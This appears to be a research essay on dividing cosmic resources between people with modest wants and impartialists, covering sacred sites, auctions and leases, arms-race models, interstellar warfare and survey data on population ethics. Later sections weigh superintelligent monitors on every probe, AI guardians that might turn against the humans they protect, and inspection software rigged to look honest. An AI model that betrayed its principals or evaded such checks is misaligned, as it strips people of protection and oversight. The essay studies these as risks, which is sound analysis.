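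Courts have tried both division and compensation at Ayodhya in northern India, where a Hindu mob demolished a sixteenth-century mosque in 1992. In 2010 a court split the 2.77 acres of disputed land equally among three claimants, two Hindu and one Muslim, and all three appealed. In 2019 India's Supreme Court awarded the whole site to the Hindu side for a temple and ordered the government to give the Muslim side five acres elsewhere, nearly twice the disputed area. A leading Muslim organisation still said Muslims could not accept land in exchange for a mosque. This fits Tomasik's point that people rarely give up something sacred for something that isn't.

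These disputes are unusually bitter, and they don't show how common such wants are. Most of Earth's land is not sacred to two religions. But someone who cares more about one contested hill than about anything else would be badly off under any division that denied it to her, whatever else she received.

### When differing tastes help

People want to live in different places, which makes many other deals easier. Someone who wants to stay near Earth loses little by giving up distant galaxies. *Stratified Utopia* describes a cosmos divided into shells around Earth. In the innermost shell, people still drive cars, do ordinary jobs and go to parties at weekends, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. People further out live for centuries or inhabit virtual worlds. The outermost shells might hold only matter arranged to produce as much value as possible.

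The essay's author thinks this outcome is desirable but gives it only about a 5% chance. This comes from multiplying four rough guesses:

- 75% that resources go to whoever values them most
- 50% that ordinary and unusual values have comparable influence
- 45% that they still want different resources
- 30% that the division lasts

Religious attachments to Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges seem likely to stay tied to those places. But people might also come to care about distant galaxies, for instance if they tell their AIs to make them as rich as possible.

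People who want nearby places, such as Earth, may also disagree about what those places should be like. One commenter asked whether anyone who wanted to live forever or have a mechanical body would have to leave Earth. The author replied that they could stay if their neighbours didn't mind, or that everyone might keep a traditional human self on Earth and send copies into space. Another commenter raised a harder case, in which one person finds wild nature horrifying because animals suffer in it and another would feel tortured in a world that AIs managed completely. The author replied that people who hate suffering in nature usually care about how much of it there is, so they would care more about distant galaxies than about Earth. That seems right for most of them, but it doesn't help with someone who cares only about whether there is suffering on Earth, and the author admits to having no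 good answer for that case.

### The Solar System as a home and a base

People with everyday values want the Solar System because it is home. Impartialists may also want it, at least at first, because the first probes have to come from there.

The two uses need not interfere much. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so solar collectors could capture nearly all the rest without reducing the sunlight that reaches Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg propose that machines build the collectors out of Mercury, which would mean losing a planet that hardly anyone wants to live on.

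Deciding who controls space is a harder problem than finding enough of it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority by seizing unclaimed resources in the Solar System. Those resources could supply about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the leader could outgrow everyone else without attacking anybody.

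Suppose two groups each double their energy supply every year, and one starts five years before the other. The leader always has 32 times as much as its rival (2^5), so it holds 97% when together they are using all of the Sun's output. Either group could also lose its chance at Mercury's material by waiting while its rival dismantled the planet, since most of the mass would be removed in the last few years.

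Someone who only wants to live quietly on Earth still has a reason to care who controls Mercury. If impartialists took the Sun's energy first, their goodwill might be the only thing stopping them from later taking Earth too. If existing people took it first, they could block all launches. Each side therefore has a reason to rush for the same resources, even though both could have what they ultimately want.

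One solution would be to lease Mercury to the impartialists for long enough to launch their probes. Forethought recommends explicitly temporary rules for decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, including how to use space resources. A rule could lapse after 20 years unless the parties renewed it. If AIs could do centuries of thinking in that time, it might be better to set the limit as a fixed amount of computation. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a precedent. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

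A lease works only if somebody can make the tenant leave. After a billionfold increase in energy (about 30 doublings), probably nobody could. The parties would therefore need to end the lease, or fix each side's share of the energy, while they were still similar in strength.

Leases are less suitable for people's homes. *Stratified Utopia* considers devoting all resources to ordinary values for a million years and then to the other values. When the million years ended, the people living on Earth would lose their homes, and the new owners could dismantle every sacred site. Dividing resources by place instead of by time avoids this.

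### Three people and one valley

Mazor (2022), in *On environmental justice, Part II*, asks how to divide the natural world equally when people value its parts differently. Nobody would want an equal fraction of every lake and mountain. A common test of fairness is that nobody would prefer somebody else's share to their own. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed meeting this test with an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to bid. Mazor adds that the shares can consist of rights as well as land. For example, heirs who are happy to share a holiday home don't have to divide it or sell it, since each can have a right to use it and a right to stop the others from wrecking it.

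Suppose three people have equal claims to one valley and 240 distant stars. One wants to live in the valley, one to worship there and one to keep it wild. Sole control of the valley is worth as much as 90 stars to the resident, 60 to the pilgrim and 30 to the ecologist, and every extra star is worth the same to all three, however many they already have. The table shows what each person's share is worth to her, in stars.

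| Method | Resident | Pilgrim | Ecologist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation, with a third of the time each | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| Auction with equal money | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| Common ownership, leased to the resident | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation, open to all three | 140 | 120 | 100 |
| Replicas for the resident and the ecologist | 169 | 139 | 109 |

In the auction, the resident can get the valley for 60 stars, since nobody else will pay more. Everything on offer is then worth 300 stars, so each person can afford 100 stars' worth. The resident gets the valley and 40 stars, and the others get 100 stars each. None of them would rather have another's share, although the pilgrim would be equally happy with the resident's. If the three own the valley jointly and split a total rent of 60 stars from the resident equally, the result is the same, except that the valley returns to all three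 when the lease ends.

Under preservation, nobody builds in the valley and everyone may visit. In the table, each person is assumed to get two thirds of what sole control is worth to her. Preservation produces more total value than the auction as long as that fraction is above one half. The last row applies if the resident and the ecologist are each fully satisfied with a replica that takes one star to build, so the pilgrim can have the original.

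The auction works because extra stars compensate the people who lose, but they can't compensate anyone who wants only one star. If nobody wanted more than one, all three people would bid everything they had beyond their first star, and they would tie. Although satiable wants make it easy to divide galaxies, they make it harder to compensate someone for losing a unique place. The losers may have to receive other unique places instead. An auction of all Earth's valleys, islands and old towns could satisfy many people if they had different favourites, but it would do little for those who all wanted the same one.

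Taking turns may suit very long-lived people. The Grand Canyon has about five million visitors a year, and at that rate everyone alive could spend a day there within about 1,700 years. But if each person wanted the canyon to herself for a day, the queue would last 23 million years. Taking turns also fails when one user can spoil the place for the next, or when a use, such as growing a forest, takes longer than a turn.

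Abundance makes preservation easier. Mazor thinks that even a poor generation would be wrong to mine the Grand Canyon, because future people have claims to it too, but that it may mine an unremarkable small canyon. People who could get their metals from asteroids would hardly ever face this choice. They would also find it easier to respect the claims of people not yet born, because far more people can have a right to visit a place than a right to own it.

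### Whether a replica is good enough

A commenter on *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier* claims that virtual utopias will be "strictly better than real" ones because the laws of physics constrain them less, and doubts that anyone would choose to build a utopia in the real world. That may be true of someone who wants beautiful scenery. If 90% of people were satisfied with virtual or physical copies of Earth and moved there, those who stayed would have 18 hectares each.

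Many people care about an object's history as well as its qualities. In 2008 the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a machine that appeared to copy objects. Most children wanted the original back if it was a toy or blanket they slept with, but they were often happy to take the copy of an ordinary toy. Even a perfect copy would not have been the blanket a child had slept with for years. The experiment doesn't show how adults would feel about a copy of their home town once they had lived in the copy for a century and it had a history of its own.

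Traditions differ on what makes something the original. Priests at Ise in Japan have the shrine buildings rebuilt every 20 years on a neighbouring plot, and worshippers don't regard the new ones as fakes. But the buildings stay in Ise, so the custom is better evidence that people will accept new materials than that they will accept a copy on another planet. *Stratified Utopia* also suggests that people who learn more physics from superintelligent AI might stop seeing a sacred site as a single thing that persists through time. They might then accept a copy, though a believer could regard that change of view as losing her faith.

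A replica could also satisfy people who didn't know it was one. If someone secretly replaced Earth with a perfect copy overnight, everyone would feel the same the next day. Nobody would have lost anything on a person-affecting view that counts only how people feel, but everyone who wanted to live on the original Earth would be worse off, without knowing it, on a view that counts whether people get what they want.

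## Security as a demand without a natural limit

A woman who wants only her home town, or a single star, still has to be able to keep it. If a neighbour with a thousand stars could take hers whenever he liked, she might want a thousand of her own to fight him off. Her safety depends on her strength relative to other people's, so the resources she needs to be safe rise with what they have. Premise 3 could therefore be false even if existing people's private wants are modest.

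### The security dilemma

No world government protects countries from each other, so they keep armies. A country's neighbours can't be sure that its army is only for defence, so they arm themselves too, and everyone may end up poorer and no safer. This can happen even if no country wants to conquer another. The political scientist John Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950.

Suppose two people want one star each, and each would win a fight with a probability equal to her share of their combined military strength. If both want to be 99% sure of winning, each has to be 99 times as strong as the other, which is impossible no matter how many galaxies they own.

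But suppose a unit of defence can hold off 99 units of attack. Two equally strong people would then each be 99% sure of repelling the other, even with tiny arsenals. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, doesn't alarm its neighbours, because it can't move. The difference may be harder to see in space, where lasers that push probes up to speed could also burn a neighbour's habitats. A group preparing to settle distant galaxies might therefore look as if it were preparing for war.

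### What a contest costs

A standard model from economics gives an idea of how much such rivalry could waste. Two parties fight over a prize worth V. One spends x and the other spends y, and each wins with probability equal to its share of the total. The first party's expected gain is

V × x/(x + y) − x

It keeps raising x until one more unit of spending adds only one unit to the expected prize, which happens when

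V × y/(x + y)^2 = 1

The other party faces the same condition with x and y swapped, so both spend the same amount and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1. Each therefore spends V/4, and together they use up half the prize's value. Each expects to gain V/4, but would have gained V/2 if they had split the prize without fighting.

With n parties, each spends V(n − 1)/n^2, for a total of V(n − 1)/n. Ten parties waste 90% of the prize and a hundred waste 99%.

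Abundance doesn't solve this problem, because the loss grows in proportion to V. Two parties fighting over 10^18 stars would use up the equivalent of 5 × 10^17 of them, or about 60 million for every person alive.

The model assumes that the parties value resources linearly, can't make a deal, and fight once for the whole prize. It also assumes that doubling a party's spending doubles its odds of winning. If doubling it multiplied the odds by four, two parties would together spend the entire prize, and if it multiplied them by only 1.4, they would spend a quarter of it.

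Another assumption is that both sides' spending is equally effective. The table shows what happens if one party already owns the prize and its spending is more effective than the attacker's.

| Value of a unit of defence, in units of attack | Share of the prize that both sides spend | Chance that the owner keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 91% |
| 100 | 2% | 99% |

If attack had the hundredfold advantage instead, the two sides would again spend only 2%, but the owner would lose 99% of the time. Low military spending therefore doesn't always mean that people are safe.

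### Greed and fear

Satiable wants could make an arms race worse. Someone who owns a thousand stars and has a use for only one gives up nothing she values by spending the other 999 on weapons. If each further weapon makes the star she uses a little safer, she will spend all 999. Premise 4 would then fail, because she would leave nothing for impartialists.

On the other hand, people with satiable wants have less reason to attack. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who says that prosperity gives a conqueror more to seize but also makes people more content with what they have. He argues from empirical evidence that people become satiated quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. Assadi cautions that this depends on present human psychology, which could change.

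Suppose someone benefits equally from every doubling of her energy supply, and she and a rival each have the output of one Sun. Taking his would give her one more doubling. If losing would return her to today's average energy use, she would lose 78 doublings, so she should attack only if she is about 99% sure of winning. Someone who valued each unit of energy equally would attack at any chance above 50%, even if defeat meant losing everything.

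But she may also attack out of fear. If whoever strikes first wins 90% of the time, she should strike first once she thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that he will. He can work this out too, so he has a reason to fear her, even if neither of them wants the other's star.

### War between galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, asks whether attack or defence would be easier in a fully settled universe. He considers civilisations that have developed all the technology known physics allows. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains the argument using two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each controlled by one civilisation.

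Lasers are the most frightening weapon because no warning can arrive before the beam. Wiblin suggests that an attacker might deliver 10^35 watts to a planet-sized target, enough to blow Earth apart in about a millisecond. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes just as long to arrive. The attacker could predict the positions of stars and planets well enough to hit them after those five million years, but not the positions of habitats that keep changing course at random.

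Even a fixed target would be hard to hit, because focusing infrared light on something the size of Earth from that distance would take a mirror, or a synchronised array of lasers, wider than the Sun. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, argues that the spreading of light makes both the lasers and the attacker's telescopes much less effective than Millidge claims, but agrees that defenders probably win.

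An attacker could instead launch projectiles at close to the speed of light that steer towards a target as they approach. Light from the launch would reach the defender first. The defender could then make the projectiles miss by burning out their sensors and pushing them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.

Invasion ships would be even easier to stop. They have to carry fuel for braking, and when they brake, their exhaust points at the defenders. Wiblin says the braking would be visible for thousands of years. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge adds that braking by magnetic drag would also reveal the ships, because it produces heat that radiates in every direction. Any ships that survived would be millions of light years from their supplies and would face the industry of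 an entire galaxy.

Wiblin concludes that conquerors would usually lose more than they gained, so whoever settled a galaxy first would probably keep it. He makes an exception for attackers who want to destroy another civilisation for its own sake. An attacker might also smuggle in self-replicating machines to build an army inside the defender's galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's smallest replicator weighs 30 grams, so defenders would have to be extremely good at finding small objects. Wiblin thinks they could be, if they had enough sensors and backups.

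### Why nearby shares are harder to defend

The defender's advantage depends heavily on distance. 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space* (2023) gives the example of a missile fired at someone on Mars, who would have months to move out of the way. The table shows how much warning people would have if they saw a projectile as soon as the light from its launch reached them.

| Distance | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
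| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 light years | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 20,000 light years | 2,200 years | 200 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Giving everyone alive one star would mean using stars up to very roughly 20,000 light years away, and most people would probably prefer the closer ones. Each person's nearest potential enemies could then be only a few light years away.

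Wiblin advises defenders to take stars apart and live in billions of moving habitats, since fixed targets are easiest to hit. People who want to stay on Earth, in Jerusalem for example, can't follow this advice, because Earth's orbit is predictable. The people with the most modest wants may therefore own the places that are hardest to protect.

Attackers may already have the advantage near Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking of objects in orbit all favour attack, which makes war in space more likely. Goodman recommends that the US Space Force concentrate on defensive technology and share more information. Millidge's argument is about vast distances and mature technology, so the two are compatible, but existing people have to get through the period Goodman describes first.

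Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour attackers or defenders. A commenter on *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives about an 80% chance that defenders will mostly have the advantage. That is only a guess, because there has never been a war over interstellar distances to learn from.

Strong defence would also protect people who had taken more than their share. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, so the initial division matters enormously. A group that fears being left with nothing would have a reason to claim star systems quickly, as with an early grab of the Solar System.

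Carlsmith describes how such a race could burn resources that all the racers would rather have kept. Most racers would gain from an agreement to slow down. But he also imagines "locusts", who want only to spread and consume as fast as possible, and who would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody could get them to stop by offering something in return, because speed is what they want. If burning resources makes probes faster, other groups would have to stop the locusts by force or lose galaxies to them.

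### Checking promises and keeping them

If defence isn't strong enough to keep people safe, they need an agreement or an authority that can protect them. Assadi argues that without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, competition could lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this happened with farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the same land held more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought.

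Suppose someone gives each of the three safeguards a 50% chance of failing, assuming the others have failed. If competition will certainly decide the future if all three fail, she should think there is at least a 12.5% chance that it will. To get below 0.1%, she would need to be more than 90% confident that each safeguard would hold even if the others failed.

Parties to an agreement have to be able to check each other's weapons without learning how to defeat them. A country that proved it could still retaliate after a surprise attack might reveal where its missiles are. Cryptography may one day let it prove this without revealing anything else, but inspection software can also be rigged. In 2015 the organisers of a programming contest asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear warheads honestly while accepting fakes. The winning program looked harmless but could be tricked into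 accepting an object with very little nuclear material. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling warheads it had secretly kept.

Even perfect inspections don't guarantee that anyone will keep a promise. Assadi describes two countries that agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger country might then use its new resources to demand more. He suggests that countries could deposit money they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it. A deposit may not deter someone who could gain a galaxy, and each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the robots.

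### A monitor on every probe

Distance makes enforcement much harder. If someone conquers another galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years, and none of them may want to fight a war to punish the conqueror. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure, in return for Andy running copies of Earl. From outside, a computer running copies of Earl may look just like one running hedonium. Even if Earl could tell them apart, he would keep his side of the deal for more than two million years before learning that Andy had cheated.

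Easy defence wouldn't solve every problem either. Forethought warns that settlers might create enormous suffering in a star system that nobody else could invade. Physics might also allow a single reckless group to destroy everyone, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. If there were 10^18 star systems and each had a one in a trillion chance of causing such a disaster, about a million of them would.

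Forethought's solution is to require every probe leaving the Solar System to carry a superintelligent monitor. The idea comes from *AI 2040*, a plan by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. The group's main proposal, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is to delay superintelligence until 2040.

- It would stay more powerful than everyone else in the colony, which might mean watching all large factories and any new AIs.
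- It would stop the settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating astronomical suffering or endangering the universe. Otherwise they could govern themselves.
- It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed any rules against wasteful racing.
- It could inspect and enforce contracts for people who asked it to, so a monitor in Andromeda could make sure that Andy kept his promise to Earl.

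A monitor near Andy could catch him immediately, so Earl wouldn't need an army. If all the monitors together used 1% of the accessible resources, that would be about a million times what it would take to give everyone a star, on the low estimate of 10^18 stars. That is still only a fiftieth of what two evenly matched parties lose in the contest model. A shared system also avoids the problem of two people who each want to be 99 times as strong as the other, because the same monitor can protect both.

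But a system that provides permanent protection could also rule forever. If the code were too strict or too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress for billions of years, but if it were too easy to change, someone could rewrite it for their own purposes. Forethought wants monitors to accept updates from legitimate authorities, but an update sent from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and nobody there could overrule the monitor in the meantime. Forethought therefore recommends careful reflection before anyone launches a probe.

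A fault in the design could be just as hard to fix. If every monitor shared one design with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, there would be a 1% chance of losing everything. With ten independent designs, each with the same 1% risk, the chance that all were flawed would be almost zero, but the chance that at least one was flawed would be almost 10%. Using several designs is therefore safer if a failure harms only one colony, but more dangerous if a single failure can destroy the universe.

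Forethought suggests that the monitors could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. This would limit how long people lived under surveillance, though no monitors would remain to prevent suffering afterwards. The plan also wouldn't help people who share a galaxy, because gravity will keep their stars within reach of each other. Most existing people would probably want to live in the Milky Way, so they would need protection for as long as they lived there.

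Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the monitors would enforce only a narrow code. Such guarantees would be hard to provide. Assadi notes that if future AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may be no easier to interpret than human brains. Even a mathematical proof that software follows its instructions doesn't show that the instructions are right.

### Guarantees for the weaker side

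Living people would be much weaker than the AI systems protecting them. Under Shulman and Bostrom's policy C, humans get 0.01% of the resources. If everyone else united against humans and both sides spent everything they had, humans would have a 0.01% chance of winning. If the others used only 1% of their resources, that chance would still be only about 1%.

To be 99% safe from an attack by everyone else at full strength, humans would need defences about a million times as effective as attack. With only a star each, they would need defences ten billion to a trillion times as effective. If defence had no advantage, they would need 99% of the accessible resources, which would leave almost nothing for impartialists. Humans couldn't fight such a war themselves, so their own army would consist of AIs, and they would have to trust AI systems however much they owned.

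They could try to threaten mutual destruction. A participant in the discussion of Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* doubts this would work even between superpowers, because the stronger side wouldn't believe the weaker one would destroy itself to get half the galaxy.

Most people today are far weaker than their governments, yet many live safely, partly because rulers need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour. People would therefore do better to secure guarantees while others still need their cooperation. One such guarantee could be a treaty that every military and police AI on both sides must obey. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that such a treaty could last indefinitely. Each side would need to be able to inspect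 the other's AIs before giving up its power to refuse the treaty.

Living people would probably need AI to inspect other AI, since the programming contest showed how easily harmful code can look harmless. They could use several guardians from rival developers and let a majority overrule the rest. If each of five guardians had an independent 1% chance of turning against them, the chance of three or more turning would be about one in 100,000. But if the developers had all trained their guardians in the same flawed way, the chance of a majority turning could still be 1%.

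A time limit is less useful to weak people than to strong ones. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. A guardian could do the same, and the people it protected might be unable to make it leave. If it did leave, they would have no protection. Very long-lived people would also need the guardian to be extremely reliable. For a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, its annual risk of failure could be no more than about one in 100 billion.

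Still, someone who would be weak anyway has no reason to insist on a perfect guardian. If fighting for herself gave her a 1% chance of keeping her star, she should accept a guardian with a 1% chance of betraying her, unless she could get a better one by waiting. Ten times as many stars would raise her chance in a fight to only about 9%. While she still has bargaining power, she should use it to make the guardian more trustworthy before she asks for a larger share.

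## Preferences about how the rest of the cosmos is used

Someone who has the star she wants, and a guardian she trusts to protect it, may still object to what other people do with Andromeda. Premise 4, that everything left over can go to what impartialists value, assumes that she either doesn't mind or has no say.

### Personal and external preferences

Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences from external ones in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to a summary published by BLTC Research, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Wanting a galaxy for myself is a personal preference, while wanting my neighbour to have none, or to have a bigger one, is external. External preferences therefore include malice, love and most moral convictions.

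A small share of resources may do little for someone with external preferences. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

0.8 × (how well her own life goes) + 0.2 × (share of the cosmos used as she wishes)

where both terms in brackets run from 0 to 1. If one star makes her own life as good as it can be, and other people use the rest in ways she dislikes, she is 80% satisfied. A second star would add almost nothing. To be 90% satisfied, she would need half the cosmos to be used as she wishes.

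### What such wishes would cost

Some wishes about the cosmos are less demanding. A wish for something to exist somewhere, or for a little of it to exist everywhere, usually demands little, but a wish for something to exist nowhere can demand a great deal. The table gives two versions of each of five wishes.

| Wish | Cheap version | Costly or contradictory version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is tortured | No one may deliberately cause extreme suffering | There is no suffering at all, which rules out wilderness with animals in it |
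| Wild places stay untouched | People leave the stars visible from Earth alone | People leave every galaxy alone, so impartialists get nothing |
| A faith is honoured | Every galaxy has a shrine | Everyone follows the faith, which contradicts the same wish for any other faith |
| Human culture continues | A thousand star systems preserve it | Humans govern every settled world |
| Simple minds in bliss don't fill the stars | No one creates them in the Milky Way | No one creates them anywhere, which contradicts what some utilitarians want most |

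About 9,000 stars are visible to the naked eye, or one part in 10^14 of the low estimate of 10^18 reachable stars. Reserving a thousand star systems for human culture would take one part in 10^15. On Ord's figures of 20 billion reachable galaxies and at least 10^21 stars, a shrine in every galaxy, each with its own star, would take at most one star in 50 billion.

The ban on torture should require impartialists to give up little beyond the resources needed to enforce it, since Shulman and Bostrom expect nearly every moral view to condemn creating digital minds with extremely bad lives. But it conflicts with the wishes of anyone who wants the wicked to suffer.

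Granting the last wish could mean giving up far more. Suppose that a utilitarian cares only about pleasure, and that complex, humanlike minds produce a tenth as much pleasure per unit of energy as simple ones. A ban on simple minds everywhere would then make her lose 90% of what she could have had, or 9,000 times what she gives up under policy C. An impartialist who values knowledge and friendship might lose nothing, because she wouldn't have created the simple minds anyway.

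### What people say they want

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 people in the United States. In one experiment, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, where one civilisation in each pair was ten times as large as the other. Some people were told that everyone in both civilisations was happy, and others that everyone was unhappy. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

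| Populations compared | Average answer if happy | Average answer if unhappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

People wanted more happy people only up to a point, and slightly preferred a population of one billion to one of ten billion. Their median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. They could assume that other humans lived elsewhere, so they wouldn't necessarily choose that size for all of humanity. Still, a total utilitarian who hopes for 10^35 lives shouldn't expect much enthusiasm from them. Their opposition to a large happy population was mild, and much weaker than their opposition to a large unhappy one.

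Most people don't seem to hold a strict person-affecting view either. In another experiment, 157 people imagined adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale where 4 meant no change, they rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.06 and an extremely unhappy one at 3.08.

Caviola and colleagues also found that people give suffering extra weight. They told 278 people that the happiness and suffering in an imaginary world were mild and equally intense. On average, participants said that about 60% of the population (or of each person's time) had to be happy for the world to be worth having, though the most common answer was 51%. The reviewer Bruers argues in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* that the conclusion about suffering is too hasty, because the wording of the question may have biased the answers.

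*The long term future* describes a survey of 403 college-educated Americans, who agreed only mildly (4.71 out of 7) that they hoped humanity would spread to other solar systems. Of the 75 who agreed strongly, 35 mentioned discovery, excitement or human potential, 28 mentioned survival, and only one mentioned that more people would get to exist. Of the 24 who disagreed strongly, 8 thought humanity would be a disaster for other solar systems. All the respondents had just read a passage arguing that settling the galaxy was morally imperative, so the survey probably overstates support.

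Opposition to digital minds may be a bigger problem for impartialists. In the 2023 AIMS survey, which was nationally representative of US adults, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 38% supported legal rights for it. The million watts that would give one person a lavish life could instead run 50,000 digital minds. If those minds were as happy as humans, a universal ban would forfeit 99.998% of the achievable value under total utilitarianism. But respondents were probably thinking about the next few years on Earth, and some may have wanted a ban because they thought AI was dangerous.

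### Weak responses to scale

People often respond weakly to the size of a problem. Caviola and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. They also cite a study in which people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900.

This makes some external preferences easier to satisfy. Someone who wants wild places to survive may be as happy with one protected galaxy as with a million. But it makes it harder to satisfy a wish that something exist nowhere. If one person's torture seems almost as bad as a billion people's, preventing 99.9999% of torture leaves most of the objection in place. In a pilot study with only 14 participants, researchers asked how many people would have to feel a minute of intense pleasure to justify a minute of intense pain for one person. Nearly everyone who was asked said no number was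 large enough.

People may also change their minds if they think harder about scale. When Caviola and colleagues prompted people to reflect, their preference for the population with the better total became stronger. Someone who is content with one wild galaxy today might therefore want a million of them after talking to a superintelligent adviser.

### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that letting each person control her own territory can conflict with choosing a different outcome whenever everybody would prefer it. His example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same problem arises when people divide up galaxies.

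Suppose Ana and Ben each own a galaxy, and a single machine can fill one of them with simple blissful minds. Ana would most like the machine to stay off. If somebody has to use it, she would rather they use it in her galaxy than in Ben's, because there she could make sure nothing worse happened. Ben wants the blissful minds to exist, but would rather keep his galaxy free for other projects.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
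| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Neither galaxy | Ana's galaxy | Ben's galaxy |
| Ben | Ana's galaxy | Ben's galaxy | Neither galaxy |

Ana should be able to keep the machine out of her own galaxy, so "neither" beats "Ana's". Ben should be able to use it in his, so "Ben's" beats "neither". But both prefer "Ana's" to "Ben's", so each of the three options loses to another.

If Ana and Ben simply exercise their rights, Ben will fill his own galaxy, although both would rather he filled Ana's. They could sign a contract that lets him use hers if he leaves his own alone. But somebody would have to inspect both galaxies to enforce it, and Ana would give up control of her home to limit what Ben does in his.

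Ana and Ben conflict because each cares about the other's galaxy. If Ana cared only about her own, she would have no reason to prefer "Ana's" to "Ben's", and Ben could fill his galaxy without going against anything they both wanted.

### Ignoring external preferences

Dworkin thought a fair calculation should leave out external preferences, because including them counts some people more than once. Suppose two people want the same star equally, and nine others want the first to have it. If everyone's preferences count, the first person wins ten to one only because she is popular.

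It can be hard to tell which preferences to remove. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences that are based on external ones as a separate problem. For example, a man may want a home far from any digital minds because he thinks they deserve no place in society. His preference is about where he lives, but it is based on his view of digital minds.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in 1977, covering antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. It would exclude a person's wish for her rival's galaxy to burn, but not a wish for it to stay wild. Some cases would still be disputed, since a person who wants heretics punished will say her motive is justice, not malice.

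The main objection to Dworkin's proposal is that it discards moral convictions along with spite. A campaigner who wants to end slavery on another continent has an external preference, so the proposal would ignore it. Dworkin's defenders can reply that her preference isn't needed, because the slaves' own wish to be free is personal and counts in full. The same reply works for torture victims in distant galaxies, but not for lifeless wilderness, which has no preferences, or for digital minds designed never to complain. Forethought warns that people could create minds that willingly serve, and even enjoy it, in ways that might still be bad.

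The exclusion also applies to impartialists. A total utilitarian's wish for strangers to fill the galaxies is as external as her neighbour's wish that they don't. If neither counts, she has no more claim to the surplus than anyone else, and it might all go to people with selfish linear wants, such as the galaxy collectors. She could reply that her claim rests on the good of the beings who would live there, not on her own preference. But someone who believes that wilderness is valuable in itself can give the same kind of reply. I don't see how to exclude only one of them without first deciding which moral view is correct.

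Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) offers a less drastic filter. It argues that ethics should use people's informed preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. This could remove some of the opposition to large populations. In the survey of college-educated Americans, 74 people strongly preferred a civilisation of one billion to one of ten billion. Many of them cited resources (25 people) or crowding (22), although they had been told that resource depletion and overpopulation would not be problems. Only five said that humans were overrated.

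### Majority bans

The opposite approach counts external preferences as votes. Suppose that in every 100 people, 60 slightly dislike blissful galaxies and would each give up one star to ban them, one would give up 1,000 stars to keep them legal, and 39 don't care. The ban passes by 60 votes to 1, even though its supporters would together give up only 60 stars for it. Forethought lists this as one way to lose the most valuable futures, since a majority could ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. People might also vote to show loyalty to their group rather than for what they think is best.

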